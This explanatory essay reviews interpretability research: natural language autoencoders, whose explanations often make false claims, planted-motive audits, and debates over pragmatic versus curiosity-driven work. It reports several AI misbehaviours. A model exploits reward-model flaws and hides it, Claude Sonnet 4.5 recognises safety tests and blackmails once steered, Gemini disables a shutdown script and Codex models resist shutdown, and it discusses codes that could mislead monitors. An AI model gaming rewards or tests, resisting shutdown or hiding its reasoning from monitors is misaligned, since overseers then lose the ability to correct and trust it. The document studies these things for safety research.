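Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that a reconstruction score alone, however high, can't guarantee what a reader will learn from an explanation. Suppose a verbalizer always swaps the words "rewarded" and "punished", and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions and the FVE stay the same, but a person who reads the explanation learns the opposite of the truth. The same is true of any consistent relabelling that the reconstructor reverses.

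Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But codes can develop. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market listings whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording.

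### Does it help people find things?

NLAs have produced at least one useful lead on a real problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

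The researchers also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent auditing the model succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting these supposed flaws. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

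This is an improvement, with some limits. When the auditor could search the documents that contained the invented study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to one motive, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours found. The researchers had trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

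Other tests suggest that NLAs are better at revealing what a model has represented than why it acts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. Applying an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's recovered the word for most of the models.

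*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested simulatability instead. Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The researchers asked a language model to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an NLA than with the transcript alone. The NLA's explanations usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time.

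Training for a better score doesn't always make an NLA more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several abilities over 500 rounds of training, and all of them improved in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that improves the score more.

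### How much of the text is true?

NLA explanations are fluent and usually on topic, so they are likely to seem plausible. A reader who has the original text can also check the claims in an explanation about that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such claims for the Opus 4.6 NLA.

| Type of claim | Example | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
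| Entity | The text mentions a particular king | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text never mentioned. Such a claim sounds as plausible as a true one, so someone without the text would be unlikely to spot it. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring words were more often true.

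Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, even though deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction score more than deleting a false one. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the training on three open models and found that the proportion of unsupported claims rose.

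Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a language model that saw only the explanations could answer multiple-choice questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. An explanation can evidently carry a lot of correct information even when the text doesn't support most of its claims.

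Rewarding true claims directly helps, but the timing matters. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded them throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. Rewarding them only briefly, at the end of training, made the claims substantially more accurate with much less loss of detail.

### Training an NLA on false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, other researchers replicated the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, to find out how much an NLA depends on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They first added the Roman senator Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage to the end of every description. After the warm start, the verbalizer added it to every explanation. The main training, which ran for about 780 rounds, removed it completely in fewer than 100.

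Next, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions so that it would be hard to remove. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. The explanations have a length limit, and praise for Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

This is encouraging because it shows that the main training can remove some of the bias Claude introduces. But a false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor. In the last experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. They used "plausible" to mean true of the text rather than convincing.

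| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, the NLA that started from false descriptions ended with almost the same score as the normal NLA. The normal NLA became less accurate about the text as its score rose.

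The researchers suggest two reasons. Even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last word matters most for reconstruction. The false claims may also follow a pattern. If descriptions of baking recipes always mention dogs, for example, the reconstructor can learn that "dogs" means baking.

The experiment used one small, older model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims than either version, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to the largest models. But using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Lek and colleagues' tests, about 76% of claims were unsupported or contradicted even for a model with 70 billion parameters. Even one counterexample shows that a high FVE doesn't imply that the claims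 are true.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

All these checks test claims about the text. An auditor usually cares more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead its grader", which are about what a state does inside the model. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't establish such claims, even when the explanation is entirely right about the text.

Their example is an explanation with two parts. The first is that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second is that the state is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part *identifies* the state and may be enough for the reconstructor. The second *characterizes* the state by describing its role. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed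 the reconstruction, so a false account that led to the same reconstruction would score as well as the true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that some explanations describe states that affect behaviour. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's explanation to describe a penalty instead of a reward. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers. In a similar experiment with a rhyming poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation changed the rhyme about half the time.

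Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits reached states that influence the output, but reply that the state in the first experiment could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that all three might respond to the edit in the same way. The result is still better evidence than the FVE, a training score that involves no intervention on the model, because the experiment could have failed if the explanation had been wrong.

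Experiments also support the distinction between identifying and describing. Dingeto changed specific claims in a released NLA's explanations one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The test misses some effects, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the gist of the explanation.

Denamganaï gave a language model an NLA explanation and asked it to pick out the true account of a conversation from near-copies with one or two claims changed. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched performance with shuffled explanations and 100% was perfect. With the NLA explanations, the language model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Scores for Qwen were 58% to 74% with methods that only had to identify which conversation an account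 described.

A second test concerned whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which could not be determined from the conversation. A simple probe could detect this in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

### Confirming what an explanation suggests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They advise reading the explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming important findings by other means. They followed this advice themselves. In the language-switching case, for example, they used the faulty training data to confirm what the explanations had suggested.

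Šekrst and Geld reply that explanations are hardest to confirm in the cases that matter most. If a model answers in Russian, researchers can search its training data for a cause, but they may have nothing to compare with an explanation that suggests a model is hiding a goal.

A case in between is whether a model treats a safety test as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs of this on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and generally less common when they made the tests more realistic. Some internal state clearly tracks the difference between tests and ordinary conversations, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts would behave the same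 way, so these results don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

Models with planted motives offer a partial answer, because the researchers know what the auditor should find. However, tools that help audit these models may not help with behaviours that arise naturally. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools, including NLAs, and none helped predict naturally arising behaviours.

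### What a specification would have required

Someone writing a specification before the NLA existed would have had to choose among several purposes, each with its own test. Researchers have since run versions of these tests.

| Purpose | Required property | Test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest leads to an auditor | The auditor finds more than with other tools | Audit models with planted motives | Wins 12–15% of the time, against under 3% |
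| Tell a monitor what a conversation contains | Details are true | Pick the true account from close false ones | 12–25% of the possible gain, against 92–100% from the conversation |
| Predict the effect of editing a prompt | Predictions improve on those from the transcript | Make the edit and measure the change | No improvement |
| Establish why a model acted | Claims about a state's role are true | Change the state and check the predicted behaviour | Some successes in a few selected cases |

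FVE would not be a suitable pass mark for any of these purposes. A developer needs it to train the NLA, but the version trained on false descriptions scored almost as well as the normal one. That version would make a good control, as randomised models do for other methods. If this control passes a test, the test can't show that an NLA's claims are true.

For the first purpose, a team could accept many false claims if auditors could check them quickly. The specification should limit the time auditors spend on false leads, require the team to choose the layer without knowing where the planted motive is represented, and state how much text the NLA has to cover. An NLA writes hundreds of words for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand words or word fragments.

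The last purpose needs a much stricter specification. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part of an explanation that identifies a state separately from the part that describes its role, and giving the error rate on claims that people can check. They would treat a claim about a state's role as a hypothesis, and keep it out of an audit's record, until it passed an intervention test. An auditor could investigate an NLA explanation that suggests a model was misleading its grader, but couldn't report this as the model's motive based on the explanation alone.

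## Should the goal come before the method?

When a bank has to explain why it refused an application, it is hard to dispute that the goal should come before the method, because the applicant needs to act on the explanation. The dispute is mostly about research, where people often don't know what they will find or who will use it. For example, researchers learned much of what natural language autoencoders are good for only after the method existed, which is a problem for the view that a purpose should always come first.

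### Pursuing the end directly

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes furthest in arguing that the goal should come first. Krishnan argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property, such as using few features, captures what people mean by them. People often want interpretability only as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook solutions that don't involve interpreting anything.

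Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. Someone who asks a colleague why she gave an answer wants to hear her reasons, not which of her neurons fired. Similarly, an accurate account of how a network reached its output may not give anyone a reason to accept it, as Pedeferri (2021) explains in a summary of Krishnan's paper.

The argument works well when people can measure the outcome they care about. The validator in the bank example could see the gap in approval rates without knowing any of the model's rules. She needed to examine the rules only to find out which ones widened the gap.

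Choosing the goal first works less well when nobody has fully stated the goal. Someone had to read the rule about asthma before the pneumonia team noticed that it couldn't answer its real question from its records. Krishnan's conclusion is compatible with this, since Krishnan doesn't claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

### A change of direction at Google DeepMind

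Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up this aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's two main reasons: progress toward the aim had been disappointing, and newer models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

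The team now starts a project from a real goal, which it calls a North Star. All of its goals are about making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well. Most of them involve future models, so the team measures progress on a proxy task that it can run today. For example, if the goal is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested, the proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the real goal.

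They then try the simplest methods. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, and *steering*, which means adding something to the model's internal state or subtracting something from it. They design a new method only if these fail.

In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This could have been self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give the shutdown instruction priority, it always complied, so they stopped without examining its internal state.

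### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

The team's main regret concerns sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into a few features. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to make any internal state readable. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt the state and how few features they needed. These aims conflict, so training has to balance them. In simplified form, it minimises

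reconstruction error + λ × number of features in use

where λ sets how much brevity matters. The team found designs with a lower error for the same number of features, but it couldn't say what the improvement was worth. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive. Nobody knew what a user could do with an error of 8% that she couldn't do with one of 10%.

The researchers learned much more when they gave the autoencoders tasks.

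| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detect a known concept in unfamiliar kinds of data | The team predicted that probes built on a few features would generalise better, but they mostly didn't |
| Remove knowledge from a model | Poor |
| Suppress a model's awareness of being tested | No better than simple steering |
| Find something nobody had thought to look for | Useful, for example in uncovering a hidden goal |

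The first result has at least one exception. In work by Nguyen and colleagues that the team cites, sparse autoencoders did better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the autoencoders help researchers who don't know what is going on inside a model, but do worse than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. The team cut back its work on autoencoders because their usefulness didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

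This case is better evidence for choosing a test early than for choosing a goal early. The team had always aimed to make internal states readable, but it lacked a test that could show whether it was getting closer.

One of the successes even began without a target. Two researchers the team supervised were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, and happened to find features that were active when a model could recall facts about the person or thing in question. They then tested the finding by adjusting the features. This could make the model invent facts when it would otherwise answer "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to questions it could get right.

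### The model that recognised the test

The team's leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic ran its usual tests for *misalignment*, behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, such as blackmail. The measured rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering. The researchers took a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and calculated

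v = internal state on the test prompt − internal state on the real-user prompt

When they then subtracted a multiple of *v* from Sonnet's internal state during the misalignment tests, the measured rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind takes this to show that researchers can do valuable work with very partial understanding, and that a single pair of prompts can match a technique the field had spent years on.

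The 8% may not be how often Sonnet would misbehave with real users. The vector might also contain something related to bad behaviour, so subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour rather than reveal it. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would be a useful comparison. The result also depended on the choice of vector, since several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was in a test without leading to any blackmail.

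The experiment is an imperfect argument for choosing the goal first, because it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not during the research. An early target could have done harm here. If the researchers had set out to raise the misalignment rate, they could have kept trying vectors until one made the model behave badly, and they would have learned little about Sonnet from the result.

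### Judging research by the decisions it enables

By 2025, interpretability researchers were used to a sceptical reception. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, despite a growing number of successes. In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed to answer the sceptics by making practical decisions a standard for the whole field. They rate a piece of work on how precisely it describes an action someone could take, and on how well the researchers have shown that the action helps. Their checklist asks researchers to

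1. name a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve;
2. identify who would act on the findings;
3. state what decision or change the findings support;
4. carry out that action where possible and measure its effect;
5. test it on large models and realistic data;
6. check that it beats standard methods such as prompting, works in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact and is useful to its audience.

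The second item matters because different people can act on different things.

| Audience | What they might do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data, remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of errors |
| Specialists such as doctors | Check the reasoning, change how they work | Explanations in terms of their field |
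| End users | Accept or override an output | A short reason in plain language, controls for adjusting the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

The sixth item is probably the hardest to satisfy. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, also included ordinary methods, and prompting and further training often controlled language models better than the interpretability methods did. Even at a workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough.

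A false explanation can also change a decision, so changing a decision is not enough by itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed law students misleading rules that changed whether the students would deploy a biased model. Measuring the effect of the action, the fourth item, protects against this.

The standard could also discourage some good work. A method that examines a model's internal state usually takes more effort than a prompt. If both are judged on the same task, researchers may drop a method that helped them understand the model but didn't outperform the prompt. Orgad and colleagues want to avoid this, and say that exploratory work without an immediate use is essential. A journal or funder that adopted their checklist would also have to make room for such work.

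### The case for curiosity

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied to DeepMind with a story about glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were doing practical and very valuable work making lenses for spectacles. After a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass in 1608, Galileo built his own from Murano glass and raised the magnification from about three times to twenty. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the spyglass could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

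Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. For the first time, people have a second example of intelligence, and they can take it apart. Researchers should therefore ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. Bau's own lab also works on detecting deception and on helping people learn from AI. Bau considers helping people learn from AI the most important of the three goals.

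A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay to say more about the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The revised story is a better guide to whether the goal should come before the method. Galileo had a question that his observations could help answer, but he had no application in mind.

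One famous success can't show how often curiosity leads to useful results, since few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing. But Orgad and colleagues give some examples from AI. Research on *induction heads*, components of language models that help them continue patterns from earlier in a text, influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. Orgad and colleagues also credit a 2021 account of how language models store information with inspiring later methods for editing what a model knows.

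A stronger objection, from a commenter on DeepMind's post, is that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries. Before developing their theories, Newton and Darwin could not have said how those theories would change the world, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

Google DeepMind's researchers disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, but they agree that some people should do it. They argue that the field currently does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. They offer little evidence for this, and admit that they find it hard to tell how much of the field is still trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues points to a different imbalance. In most of the explainability papers they reviewed, researchers proposed a new method without formally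 defining what explainability should achieve. Many of those researchers may have started with a method and had no use or question in mind.

DeepMind's own rule allows open-ended exploration. Researchers pick a setting where they are likely to find something important, such as a leading model that misbehaves, and explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They then look for a task that would show whether they have found anything real, which they need not have chosen in advance. If they can't find one, they should extend the period at most once.

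Strictly requiring researchers to choose a goal first would have ended at least one project that DeepMind's team admires. Researchers working with Lindsey began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's internal state that seemed to represent the character. This led to the practical question of whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind explains the exception by saying that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover. That may be right, but a young researcher can't easily know whether her own judgement is good enough to justify an exception.

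### When a proxy task stops tracking the goal

A team that chooses its goal well can still go wrong if it improves only on the proxy task. Suppose a benchmark for lie detectors contains 100 lies, and in 90 of them the model first writes something like "I should lie now". A detector that only looks for such admissions scores 90%. If a dangerous model would never write one, the detector would catch none of its lies. Months of work could then raise the score from 90% to 95% without making anyone safer.

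Google DeepMind uses a similar detector to warn about this risk. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to change the proxy if it does. It also criticises a proxy task that it otherwise likes, in which researchers try to discover a hidden goal that others have trained into a model. The investigators had training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some of them could succeed with little more than a clever search. Nobody knows whether such a search would work on a model whose goal arose by accident.

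The advice leaves open who should look for these problems, and when. People who have spent a year improving a score are not the best judges of whether it still means anything. A team could ask outsiders to write new tasks at fixed intervals and keep the tasks secret until the method is finished. If the score on the familiar task rises while the score on the new ones stays flat, the proxy has drifted from the goal. Bazzani and Mossing caught this kind of drift in natural language autoencoders because they tracked several abilities besides the training score.

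Even new tasks can't fully solve the problem for a goal that concerns future models. They would all still use current models, so they could share a flaw that appears only when the future models exist.

### Whether the interpretation is true

Lee and colleagues put a different requirement first in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026). They argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone relies on it to evaluate a model. That means an experiment could prove it wrong, it holds up in new conditions, and it helps people anticipate failures they haven't yet seen.

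One of their examples is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine *el doctor*. If researchers find a unit inside the model that causes this choice, but every doctor in their test sentences is a man, they can't tell whether the unit responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would show that the model is biased. Sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, would help researchers tell which it is.

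Features from sparse autoencoders often fail such tests. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests, which researchers had found in chat conversations but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Steering with features also works on some inputs and fails on others, or changes behaviour it was meant to leave alone.

Success on a task doesn't meet this requirement by itself. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the vector Lindsey's team subtracted might represent awareness of fiction rather than of tests. Subtracting it could raise the measured misalignment rate either way, but researchers who misunderstood the vector would be surprised when the method failed on a test that didn't read like fiction.

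This view is closer to DeepMind's than it first appears, because DeepMind accepts a correct prediction as a proxy task if the prediction is about the model's behaviour and not just about other interpretability concepts. Lee and Barez also co-wrote the actionability paper with Orgad, so they presumably see the two standards as compatible, even though a true interpretation can be useless and a false one can be useful for a while.

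### What remains in dispute

Leo Gao of OpenAI still argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), but agrees with DeepMind that researchers need regular evidence of progress. One of Gao's measures is whether a model still performs a task after researchers switch off everything their explanation leaves out. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move to stricter ones. DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want work on it to stop.

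They disagree more about how far different kinds of knowledge will transfer to future models. Gao compares pragmatic fixes to changing a program's settings at random until it works, which gives no warning of when it will break again. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Gao also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. In OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights, researchers can explain similar behaviours with about six channels and units. But those models are small, and nobody has yet explained a leading model in this way.

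A commenter under Gao's post doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because a person can't hold all its detail in mind. The commenter adds that even one fully reliable answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. DeepMind notes another difficulty: when researchers disable one component, others may take over its work, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

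So far, neither approach has good evidence of transfer. The refusal feature failed on a different kind of text within the same model. DeepMind's pragmatic explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown did not fully hold for some of OpenAI's Codex models, which the research group Palisade later found occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. For a fairer comparison, both sides would need to write down their methods and predictions now, then apply them unchanged to the next generation of models.

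The other disagreement is about time. Google DeepMind wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence is only two to five years away. Suppose a pragmatic project has a 50% chance of success and would be worth 1 if it succeeded, while full understanding would be worth 20. The pragmatic project's expected value is 0.5. The expected value of full understanding is 0.4 if it has a 2% chance of arriving in time, and 1 if it has a 5% chance. The choice depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate, and that probability could change quickly if AI systems began to do much of the research.

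DeepMind's team has kept to its plan since the announcement. In later research updates, Engels and others report that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting behavioural differences between models. They also trace many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the training stage where it learns from example answers, which gives its developers a specific place to look when they want to change one.
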